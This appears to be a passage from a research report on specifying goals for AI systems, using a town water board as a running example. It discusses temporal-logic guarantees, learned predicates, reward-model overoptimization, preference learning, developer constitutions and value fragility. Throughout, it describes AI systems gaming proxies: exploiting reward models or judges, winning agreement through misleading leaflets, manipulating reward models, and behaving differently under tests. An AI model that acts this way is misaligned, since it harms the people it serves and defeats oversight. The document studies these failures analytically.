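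Unless the world model's error rate ε is exactly zero, the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ falls towards zero as n grows, so "always" is too strong a condition to guarantee.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a system can learn to satisfy a formula with a guarantee if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true. "The water is safe for the next 100 hours" is finitary, but G(safe) and F repaired are not. The guarantee is that, for any margin of error and any level of confidence short of certainty, a known number of trials is enough to find, with that confidence, a policy within that margin of the best one in every environment of a given size.

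Their proof uses pairs of environments much like the two pump schedules, which a learner can't tell apart until it sees a rare event of probability p. To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

trials. For 95 per cent confidence and a one-in-a-million event, that is about 2.3 million trials, or 263 years at one an hour. And since the learner doesn't know p, it can't know that even this number is enough. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing learning algorithms and found that the number of trials they needed rose steeply as p fell.

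These results are about learning by trial and error. A verifier has a world model that already contains the probabilities, and existing algorithms can find the best policy for an LTL formula in a known model. But somebody has to build the model, and observation alone cannot show that a probability is exactly zero. The modeller needs another reason to believe that it is zero, such as a mechanical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far. Similar knowledge also helps learners. Yang and colleagues note that a guarantee becomes possible again if somebody knows how small the smallest non-zero probability in the environment is.

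### What time limits and discounts recover

The simplest remedy is a time limit. "The water is safe for the next 8,760 hours" is finitary, so a system can learn it with a guarantee, and a small ε no longer invalidates the proof. A time limit also fits the idea of short, renewable authorisations.

Some formulas that differ in meaning over infinite time become equivalent when time has an end. G F inspected means that inspectors keep coming back forever, while F G inspected means that from some point on they never leave. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) points out that on finite sequences both kinds of formula mean only that the predicate is true at the last step. A time limit also allows a plan that keeps the town supplied until 31 December by emptying the reservoir. The designers can add a condition on the final state, for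 example that the reservoir is still at least half full, but then they have to anticipate everything the town will need afterwards.

The other remedy is to discount the formula itself. Alur and colleagues study a logic in which each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1, and a formula gets a score from 0 to 1 instead of being true or false. F p scores λⁿ if p first becomes true at step n, and G p scores 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n. They give a learning algorithm with a guarantee for this logic and show that a reward machine reproduces the scores exactly if all the operators share one λ.

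Discounting suits "supplied", because the board wants water sooner, but it suits "safe" badly. With λ = 0.999 per hour, a system that contaminates the water after exactly one year scores 0.99984 for G(safe), almost the same as one that never does. The designers could use a λ much closer to 1 for safety than for supply, but the best policy for a formula with different discount factors may need infinite memory. For the water board, a time limit with a condition on the final state looks like the better choice, since it at least clearly separates acceptable histories from unacceptable ones.

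### The predicates carry the meaning

Both of the grand goals can be written as grammatically correct LTL formulas, G(the overseers approve) and G(humanity benefits), but it is difficult to define their predicates so that a machine can evaluate them. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, lists definitions of safety that range from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen". These two definitions have the same temporal structure, but a machine can evaluate only the predicate in the first.

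The theorems about learning and rewards assume a function that evaluates the predicates, so proving them doesn't require explaining where that function comes from. Alur and colleagues assume a labelling function that lists the predicates that are true in each state, and Yang and colleagues describe theirs as a classifier that maps states to truth values.

A sensor can show whether "chlorine is below 4 milligrams per litre" is true. For "the water is safe", chemists can write a long list of limits, and people can argue about what is missing. "The residents agreed to the new tariff" is much harder, because no sensor detects agreement. The board could count signatures, but people sign things they have misunderstood or feel unable to refuse, and a system that needs signatures may get them most easily with a misleading leaflet. "Harm" is also difficult to define, although researchers have proposed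 formal definitions. According to *Science of Safe AI*, formal verification often can't handle such semantic properties at all, because they typically have no analytical form.

One way round this, at level 4 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, is to let a neural network supply the predicate. The board would collect records of past consultations, such as letters, minutes and survey replies, and ask people to mark which show real agreement. Developers would train a network N on these examples to give any new record x a score between 0 and 1, and define "agreed" as N(x) > 0.9. The formula G(new tariff → agreed) then has an exact mathematical meaning, because N, though very large, is a mathematical function.

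However, a verifier can prove only that G(new tariff → N(x) > 0.9). This doesn't establish that N scores a record above 0.9 only when the residents have agreed. The evidence for that is the network's performance in tests, which is the kind of evidence the guarantee was supposed to improve on. The world model also becomes harder to build, because it must now predict letters and meeting minutes as well as flows and pressures.

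Good average accuracy is not enough if the system searches for plans that N accepts. Suppose N accepts every plan the residents would really agree to and wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 of the others. If the system considers 100,000 plans, and the residents would really agree to 10 of them, N accepts those 10 and about 100 others. N is then right about 99.9 per cent of all the plans, but the residents would not really agree to about 91 per cent of the plans it accepts. A system that picks the cheapest accepted plan may do even worse than one that picks at random, if plans that mislead people also tend to be cheap.

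Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, for instance that small changes to an input never change the output, but that output may still be wrong. *Science of Safe AI* adds that such work on vision systems often considers narrow mathematical disturbances, whereas real ones come from rain, fog or people altering the scene. Monitoring the system while it runs doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody yet has the correct answer to compare with the network's output.

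A learned predicate inside a formula still has an advantage over a network that judges whole plans. The temporal part of the proof is exact, so if N correctly identifies agreement, no tariff ever changes without agreement. People also know which component they are trusting and can test it separately. They can make false acceptances rarer by setting a high threshold, so that most mistakes are refusals, or by requiring several networks to concur. However, networks trained on the same examples may well make the same mistakes.

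### Translating ordinary sentences into formulas

Few board members can write LTL, so researchers are testing whether language models can translate natural language into LTL for them. The measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports between 94.5 and 96.7 per cent exact matches on three academic benchmarks, but the formulas in those benchmarks are short and regular, and they use placeholders such as "p1" instead of real predicates. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) finds that accuracy drops severely when a translator also has to connect the predicates to conditions in a concrete world.

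A formula can be grammatical and still have the wrong meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7 per cent of the system's outputs were well-formed, but only 27.8 per cent were equivalent to the intended formula. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 7 and 15 per cent on the same test, though all three are old models. Software checks can help weak translators a good deal. In *LTLGuard* (2026), they raised the small model Mistral-7B's share of correct formulas from 7.1 to 40.0 per cent.

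In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on harder formulas. They generated 1,475 formulas at random, turned each into a stilted English sentence by fixed rules, and had three language models paraphrase it, which gave 5,900 pairs of sentence and formula. With a few worked examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68.98 per cent correctly and GPT-5.5 translated 66.75 per cent. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Some of the apparent errors came from the English. People reviewed the sentences that every model got wrong and rewrote 29.3 per cent of the paraphrases, after which average scores were about ten percentage points higher. This benchmark also uses placeholders for the predicates, so it tests only the logic.

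Random formulas are not much like the requirements people write. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) took 15 sentences from real software documents, had six models translate each one five times, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. Averaged over the models, the share of correct translations ranged from 17 per cent for one requirement to 100 per cent for others. The test is small, but it suggests that only some ordinary requirements are already easy to translate.

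Newer models will probably score higher, but small error rates compound over a whole specification. If the board's charter has fifty requirements, and a model translates each correctly with probability 0.95 and makes errors independently, the chance that all fifty are right is about 8 per cent.

Better models also can't remove ambiguity from the sentences being translated. Newcomb and Ochoa used their own formulas only as guides, because a requirement in ordinary language often has several correct translations. Suppose the board writes, "Residents must get a warning before we cut off the water." One translation is ¬cut U warned, where "cut" marks the hour in which a cut begins. A single leaflet before the first cut satisfies this, however many cuts follow. Adding G(cut → X(¬cut U warned)) requires a new warning before each further cut. But U requires its second part to happen eventually,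 so the longer formula also obliges the board to send another warning after its last cut, even if it plans no more cuts.

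## Goals learned from human judgements or written as principles

People often find it easier to recognise what they want than to define it. The water board may be unable to write a formula for a fair drought plan, but its members can read two plans and pick the one they prefer. Developers of language models collect large numbers of such choices and train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict them. They then use the reward model's scores to train another system or to select among that system's outputs. Some companies also describe in ordinary language how their systems should behave, and have a model interpret the description.

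### How developers train a reward model

A judge, who may be a person or another AI system, looks at two outputs a and b and chooses one. The reward model r gives each output a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a predicted choice:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If a and b have equal scores, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance that the judge prefers a. The chance rises to 75 per cent if a scores 1.1 higher than b, and to 90 per cent if a scores 2.2 higher.

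Training adjusts the network to give the judges' choices as high a probability as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the judge's choice. If the network gave a drought plan a 75 per cent chance of being preferred, the penalty is 0.29 when the judge prefers it and 1.39 when the judge doesn't.

The formula assumes that if judges prefer a to b 75 per cent of the time and b to c 75 per cent of the time, they prefer a to c 90 per cent of the time. Real judges may not be so consistent, and a panel whose members want different things may even prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. No set of scores then fits the judgements exactly, so the network can only find the closest fit.

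### The trained network as a specification

Designers can use the trained network like a learned predicate in a temporal formula. "Every plan the system carries out scores at least 3" is an exact property, but a proof of it would show only that the network gives those scores, not that the scores are correct.

The board would also have to decide what a score of 3 means, because comparisons can't settle that. Adding 100 to every score leaves the differences the same, so it doesn't change any prediction about the judges' choices. If judges only ever compare plans for the same situation, the scores in each situation can shift separately. Two drought plans might score 5 and 4 although both would leave a hospital without water, while two good plans for a burst main score 1 and 0.

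The designers can fix this by including a reference plan for each situation, such as one the board considers barely acceptable, and requiring the system's plan to score higher by some margin. But then somebody has to supply a reference plan for every situation the system might face.

### What the data can never reveal

Even unlimited data may not determine the goal. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions would produce exactly the same data and so cannot be told apart. This ambiguity is harmless if all these functions lead to the same decision.

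One source of data is an expert's behaviour. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for it in 2000. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that even if we rule this out by assuming that the expert takes each of the best actions some of the time and never takes any other, her behaviour determines only which actions are best. If an engineer never puts too much chlorine in the water, we can infer that she thinks overdosing is worse than what she does, but not whether she thinks it is slightly wasteful or deadly. A system can copy her best actions without this information, but a verifier needs it to decide which departures from the best policy are acceptable.

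Rewards learned from behaviour can also fail in a new environment. Suppose that opening a valve leads to high pressure half the time and low pressure half the time, and the engineer's behaviour shows that opening it is worth 0 on average. High pressure could be worth 1 and low pressure −1, or they could be worth −5 and 5. If the town lays new pipes and the valve now leads to high pressure nine times out of ten, opening it is worth either 0.8 or −4, depending on which pair of values is right. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's possible outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, then for any average value, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. The proof requires that rewards can depend on the state that follows an action, as they do here.

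Comparisons can reveal more. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and compare short fragments of behaviour as well as long ones, enough comparisons determine the reward for every possible step. If they compare only complete histories, some ambiguity remains. For example, the designers could add points whenever the reservoir fills and subtract them whenever it empties. With a number Φ(s) for each state s, they would add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a complete history, these terms cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting state. They don't affect which policy is best, so they are harmless in training. But a specification such as "no single step scores below zero" could hold for one of these reward functions and fail for another.

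Judges who make mistakes can reveal more than judges who never do. A perfect judge shows only the order of the options. If a judge makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, the rate of mistakes also shows how far apart the options are, which a system needs to know to weigh risks.

This extra information is only as good as the assumption about how judges make mistakes. Suppose judges compare a full water supply, a hosepipe ban and a contaminated supply, and always know which is better but tick the wrong box one time in a hundred. All three comparisons come out at 99 to 1, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put the ban halfway between the full supply and the contaminated one. A system that maximises the expected score would then run almost a 50 per cent risk of contamination to avoid a hosepipe ban, even if the board would accept a risk of only one in a thousand. The designers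 can avoid this by asking judges to choose between gambles, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but people find such questions hard.

### Telling what people want from how they err

Skalse and colleagues assume that the learner knows how people make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only her policy π = p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it.

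Suppose a town's board votes every year to postpone replacing the old lead pipes. Its members may want safe pipes but keep procrastinating, or they may care more about this year's bills than about lead in ten years. They would vote the same way in either case, but a system meant to do what they want should replace the pipes if they are procrastinating and leave them alone if they prefer the lower bills.

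Stranger explanations can also fit the same behaviour. For example, a perfect maximiser of R acts just like a perfect minimiser of −R. More generally, for any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so −p and −R predict the same behaviour as p and R, even though −R reverses everything the person wants. Watching her in more environments won't necessarily help, although it would if we knew that she was perfectly rational.

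When several explanations fit equally well, the usual approach is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they find that this doesn't solve the problem. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds very little to the program. Some absurd explanations are probably even shorter than the true one, for instance that the person wants nothing and just follows π, or that she is rewarded for whatever she does. These need only a description of π and a few more lines, whereas the true explanation must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation needs this extra information, but they don't prove it. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one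 in which the true explanation is a single character.

If they are right, a system that relies on behaviour alone could do very badly. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function consistent with everything the person has done would give it at least half of the largest possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge what others want all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Some of these are hard to dispute. For example, assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by chance rules out the perfect minimiser. But telling procrastination from thrift requires a much more specific assumption, such as that the regret board members express about a vote shows what they really want. Speech is also behaviour,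 so an observer can't learn from behaviour alone that it is sincere.

However, these assumptions become part of the specification, and watching what people do can't fully test them. If they are wrong, more data may only make the system more confident in the wrong goal. The Bradley–Terry formula is one such assumption, because it models mistakes as random deviations from a true preference. If judges consistently favour longer plans because they look more thorough, the formula treats this as a preference for length, and the network learns that the board wants long plans.

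### How true scores rise and fall

Like a learned predicate, an accurate reward model can still fail when a system searches for outputs with high scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models that are now several generations old. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels.

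They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the GPT-3 model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards for training the GPT-3 model. They measured how far the model's behaviour had moved using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its original and optimised distributions of answers. For best-of-n sampling this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 when n is 1,000.

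With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true score was close to

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared, and any further optimisation leaves the system worse than it was at the start. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The smaller reward model's own score keeps rising throughout, so it gives no warning.

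Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave better true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Normally distributed random noise can't explain the decline, because it would make the true score lower than predicted without ever making it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model might give an absurdly long answer a very high score.

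Developers can also train a system directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that overoptimization still occurs. The reinforcement-learning formula for overoptimization also fits these methods well when GPT-4 judges answer quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models to measure how much additional data helps. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each trained model, they found the amount of optimisation that gave the highest true score. That score rose with the number of comparisons, M, roughly as a constant plus a multiple of √(log M). This formula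 explained about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation across ten settings, though log M without the square root fitted the results for the smallest reward model almost as well.

They also derive a limit from a simplified model in which the true scores of possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. If the KL divergence is at most K, no method can gain more than

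s√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

over the starting average, where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the maximum gain from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Doubling the 3.8 would take about a trillion comparisons. The simplified model is too pessimistic in one way, because in it a comparison teaches nothing about any other answer, whereas real networks generalise. But the experiments show a similar slow growth.

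A developer could try to stop optimising at the peak. The researchers could find the peak because they had the true scores. The water board doesn't have true scores, and if it did, it wouldn't need the reward model. It could ask people to check samples as optimisation proceeds, but then it would rely on their judgement again. Both experiments leave out any difference between what judges choose and what people want. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the systems they tested could not do.

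Limiting the search provides one guarantee that doesn't depend on the reward model. If the original system writes a dangerous plan with probability at most q, the chance that any of n independent drafts is dangerous is at most nq, so best-of-n sampling chooses a dangerous plan with at most that probability. If q is one in a million and n is 1,000, the bound is one in a thousand. The guarantee still requires somebody to define "dangerous" and establish q.

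### Principles in ordinary language

A written principle can cover cases that nobody has compared, and people can read and argue about it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as "our formal framework for model behavior". The document is in ordinary English, so "formal" doesn't mean mathematical here. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that the February 2025 version ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from developers who build on its models, and those instructions above users' requests.

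Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mor, Abend and colleagues report in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that it is 84 pages long and that its primary audience is Claude. It mostly explains principles instead of setting rigid rules, but it includes a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it directly in training to generate examples and rank responses. Principles can therefore enter a system through the same kind of judgement that trains a reward model, with an AI as the judge. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) applies to the company's mainline, general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

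These documents correspond to level 2 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, where the specification is a text that a black-box AI interprets. The text alone is not precise enough to check a system against. If the board's charter says "treat both sides of town fairly" and a model J rules on each plan, the exact property is "J accepts the plan", for a particular version of J with particular instructions. If the board replaces J with a newer model, it changes the specification, even if the charter stays the same. A search for plans that J accepts can also exploit J's mistakes, as it can with a reward model.

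The board wants the system to follow the spirit of its instructions. A capable language model, unlike a formula, may still understand that spirit in a case that the charter never mentions, but how often it would do so is unclear.

### Testing systems against their own principles

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow their developers' own documents. They took 46 statements from OpenAI's April 2025 Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot that Google DeepMind described in 2022. For each of the 118 statements, GPT-4.1 searched for situations that would test it, and the researchers selected 20 prompts, for a total of 2,360. They collected answers from 16 models by six developers and had language models judge whether each answer complied with the statement.

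The main measure uses a developer's model both to answer and to judge the answers against that developer's own document. Compliance was 81.6 per cent for Anthropic, 75.9 per cent for OpenAI and 64 per cent for Google. Averaging the verdicts of three judges from different companies gave similar results. Google's figure is hard to compare with the others because it measures Gemini models against rules for a much older chatbot. The models are now old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since published new versions of their documents.

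These figures don't estimate how often the models break the rules in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose prompts with a wide range of scores to include both failures and successes. Even if the 20 prompts for a statement were a random sample of real conversations and a model passed every one, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails less than about 14 per cent of the time. A system that recognises tests or meets a new kind of request might fail more often.

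The test is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If a company's model judges that one of its own answers breaks the company's rules, then something is wrong with the answer, the verdict or the rule. But if the model misunderstands the rules in the same way when it answers and when it judges, it will get a perfect score.

Ahmed and colleagues found one case where the rule seems to be at fault. Under one statement in the Model Spec, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but should also admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. When a prompt described an emergency, several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them as non-compliant. The judges had followed the wording, but most people would want the assistant to explain CPR.

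## The argument that any specification of human values is fragile

The rule that failed in the CPR case had one gap, and OpenAI could close it with an extra sentence. Some writers argue that a specification of human values as a whole could not be corrected after it failed. If a powerful enough system optimised for it, even a small error could make people lose nearly everything they care about. If a water board tried to write down everything its townspeople value, anything it forgot could then lead to that kind of loss.

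### Complexity and fragility

This argument rests on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, complexity of value, is that no short description captures what people value. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, illustrates it with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake. According to the article, nobody could encode the list in one page of Python code, because it has many items and, for many of them, no simple rule seems to separate the valuable forms from the worthless ones. The article acknowledges that nobody can establish this for certain without first settling what makes anything valuable.

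Value fragility is the claim that a small error or omission in a specification of values can lose most of what is valuable once a system strongly optimises for that specification. Yudkowsky argues for this in *Value is Fragile* (2009) by imagining three minds that each lack one human value. The first has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays a single highly optimised experience forever. The second wants the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. The third makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky doesn't know whether this case is possible. He thinks people would find each of these futures almost worthless.

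Yudkowsky claims that some omissions from a specification of human values, though not all, would each lose most of the future's expected value. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of the list of qualities whose loss would do this. He adds that we might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few. This suggests that human values are less fragile, since a specification could leave out many of them if it got the essentials right, but the essentials are complicated too. For example, a good specification of boredom has to account for people not wanting to get bored with breathing.

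Values can be complex or fragile without being both. If a town values a million things independently, and each contributes a millionth of the total value, a full description is very long, but leaving out one item loses at most a millionth of that value. In contrast, if the value of a water supply is its quantity multiplied by its safety, the formula is short, but a system that ignores safety may deliver a lot of poisonous water, which has no value.

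### From an omission to a catastrophe

The full argument combines both claims with an assumption about powerful systems:

1. People value many different things.
2. Any specification that people manage to write will omit some of these things or give them the wrong weight.
3. A system that optimises strongly for the specification will push the omitted or underweighted things to extremes.
4. For at least some of them, an extreme is enough to destroy most of the value of the outcome.

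Yudkowsky supports the last step with thought experiments and says that the full defence of his thesis relies on three quarters of what he had written on the blog Overcoming Bias. Later researchers built mathematical models in which they could state the assumptions and prove what follows from them.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so they can't all increase forever, and each has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot improves the proxy as far as it can.

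If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would improve the robot's score, so the state wouldn't be final.

Suppose the water board has £27 million a year to divide between treating the water (a), maintaining the pipes (b) and looking after the river (c). The true value of a budget is √a + √b + √c, but the designers forget the river and use √a + √b as the proxy. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the true value were ln a + ln b + ln c instead.

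| Budget (a, b, c), £ million | Proxy | True value | True value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 19) | 4.00 | 8.36 | 5.72 |
| (9, 9, 9) | 6.00 | 9.00 | 6.59 |
| (12.8, 12.8, 1.4) | 7.16 | 8.34 | 5.44 |
| (13.5, 13.5, 0) | 7.35 | 7.35 | Minus infinity |

At first the system helps the town, because the board was spending too much on the river. The true value peaks at 9, when all three budgets are equal, and falls below its starting level when the river gets less than about £1.5 million. The town's possible loss is limited with square roots, but with logarithms it grows without bound as the river's budget approaches zero.

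Pushing an omitted attribute to its floor isn't always harmful on balance. If the town had started at (1, 1, 25), its true value would have been 7, and even a budget with nothing for the river would have been an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a second theorem about when a large loss is certain. It requires that, for every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under this condition, the robot eventually takes the person below any given level of utility if the floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough for that level.

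Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. The second assumes much of what Yudkowsky wanted to show, namely that an omitted attribute can get bad enough to outweigh every gain elsewhere. This is plausible for some attributes, such as whether the water is poisonous, but it needs a separate argument for each one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid the loss in their model. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But the robot has to hold constant many things that nobody has listed for it.

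Alternatively, the person can keep revising the proxy. This doesn't help in the worst case, where the robot might do enormous damage for a tiny gain before the first revision. The only safe choice then is to switch it off immediately. But if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, the person can guarantee an improvement at each step by including in the proxy the attributes where extra resources currently do the most good. At (4, 4, 19), those are treatment and pipes, so the proxy should leave out the river. At (9, 9, 9), an extra pound does the same good everywhere, and a board that reviewed the proxy often enough would stop there. The short, renewable authorisations that Dalrymple and colleagues propose would give the board occasions to review it.

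### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Proxies can fail even when their designers forget nothing. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so the plan with the highest score probably owes part of its score to luck.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal only in the ordinary range. More chlorine makes water safer up to a point, and beyond that it makes people ill.
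- Causal: the proxy and the goal usually go together, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Good water leads to few complaints, but closing the complaints office doesn't improve the water.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims exploits the proxy. A contractor who knows which taps the inspectors sample can clean only those.

Noise may sound like the mildest of the four, but it can be serious if very large errors are common enough. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the errors follow the same curve, plans that score above 10 have an average true value of about 5, so strict selection works well. But suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are far more common than under a bell curve. If the error exceeds any number t above 1 with probability 1/t², plans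 that score above 10 have an average true value of only about 0.2, and plans that score above 100 have about 0.02. Almost every very high score then comes mostly from error, and as the system selects harder, the average true value of the plan the town gets falls toward that of a plan chosen at random.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Thomas Kwa and others found conditions in 2024 under which "catastrophic Goodhart" is likely when developers train on human feedback. Heavy-tailed error alone only wastes optimisation effort. A catastrophe requires either that a randomly chosen plan is already terrible or that the largest errors tend to fall on harmful plans.

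A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises its score and lowers the true score. Cross and colleagues also describe a 2022 paper in which Joar Skalse and others found that this is possible for essentially every pair of different reward functions, because a system can choose between plans at random. Suppose three plans have true scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and proxy scores of 1, 0.6 and 0. The proxy ranks them correctly. But a policy that picks the best plan with probability 0.55 and the worst plan otherwise scores 0.55 on both measures. Switching from that policy to the middle plan raises the proxy score to 0.6 and lowers the true score to 0.5.

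To avoid this, a proxy that distinguishes between plans at all must match the true scores except for the choice of zero point and unit. (If the system can choose only from a fixed list of plans, without mixing them, the proxy only has to rank them correctly.) Few proxies will pass such a strict test, but failing it isn't necessarily serious: in this example the town loses 0.05. Optimising a hackable proxy can do harm, but the fragility argument depends on how much harm it does.

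### How accurate a proxy has to be

Cross and colleagues ask how strict a test must be to exclude every catastrophic proxy. In their scenario, researchers train a system until its value function g passes a test of similarity to the human value function f. They then deploy it, and its optimising power k grows without limit, which concentrates probability on the states with the highest g. For example, the system could multiply each state's initial probability p(x) by e^(k·g(x)) and rescale the results to add up to 1.

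They call g "η-catastrophic" if expected human value ends up at or below η regardless of the starting probabilities and the system's method of optimisation. If η is the lowest value any state can have, they call g "catastrophic". They work out the conditions for three kinds of world.

In a finite world, f and g give each state a value from 0 to 1, and the test allows them to differ on at most a share β of the states. If people rate no state as perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test if and only if β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. A single error is enough, because g could match f everywhere except at the worst state and give that state a 1. Even if the town has a billion possible states, a safe test must allow no errors.

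The condition is easier to meet if people rate some states as perfect. A catastrophic proxy must then be wrong about all the perfect states and at least one other. So if f takes at least three different values, such a proxy can pass if and only if

β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1) / (number of states).

If 1 per cent of the town's possible states are perfect, a test that allows errors on at most 1 per cent of states excludes every catastrophic proxy. This favours goals that many outcomes can satisfy completely. However, the test can still pass a proxy that might lead to the worst outcome, because a proxy counts as "catastrophic" only if it leads there under every method of optimisation. Suppose g is right about every state except the worst one, which it rates as perfect. The system might choose that state, but g doesn't meet the definition because the system might instead choose a state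 that really is perfect.

In a continuous world, n numbers from 0 to 1 describe each state. The true value function f and the proxy g are both continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. Researchers sample states from a probability density, and g passes the test if the probability that it differs from f by more than α is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic proxy passes this test however small α and β are. They construct g by starting with f, adding a thin spike that reaches 1 at f's worst state, and adjusting the other values so that this state is g's highest point. Making the spike thinner reduces the probability that researchers sample a state inside it.

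They call this proxy "not particularly natural", and the proof does depend on spikes that can be arbitrarily thin. Suppose researchers knew that neither function can change by more than 0.1 when none of the n numbers changes by more than 0.01. A spike from 0 to 1 at the worst state would then have a minimum width. If α = 0.1 and one number describes the world, f and g would differ by more than α on at least 4.5 per cent of the states, and modest testing would reveal the spike. With thirty numbers, the region where they differ by more than α could be smaller than one part in 10³¹, and no feasible amount of random testing would find it.

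The third framework extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to proxies that omit no attributes. Human value and the proxy both rise with every attribute, but they may trade the attributes off at different rates. A state is efficient if nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. Cross and colleagues prove that if the set of possible attribute levels is bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists if and only if some efficient state has a human value of η or less.

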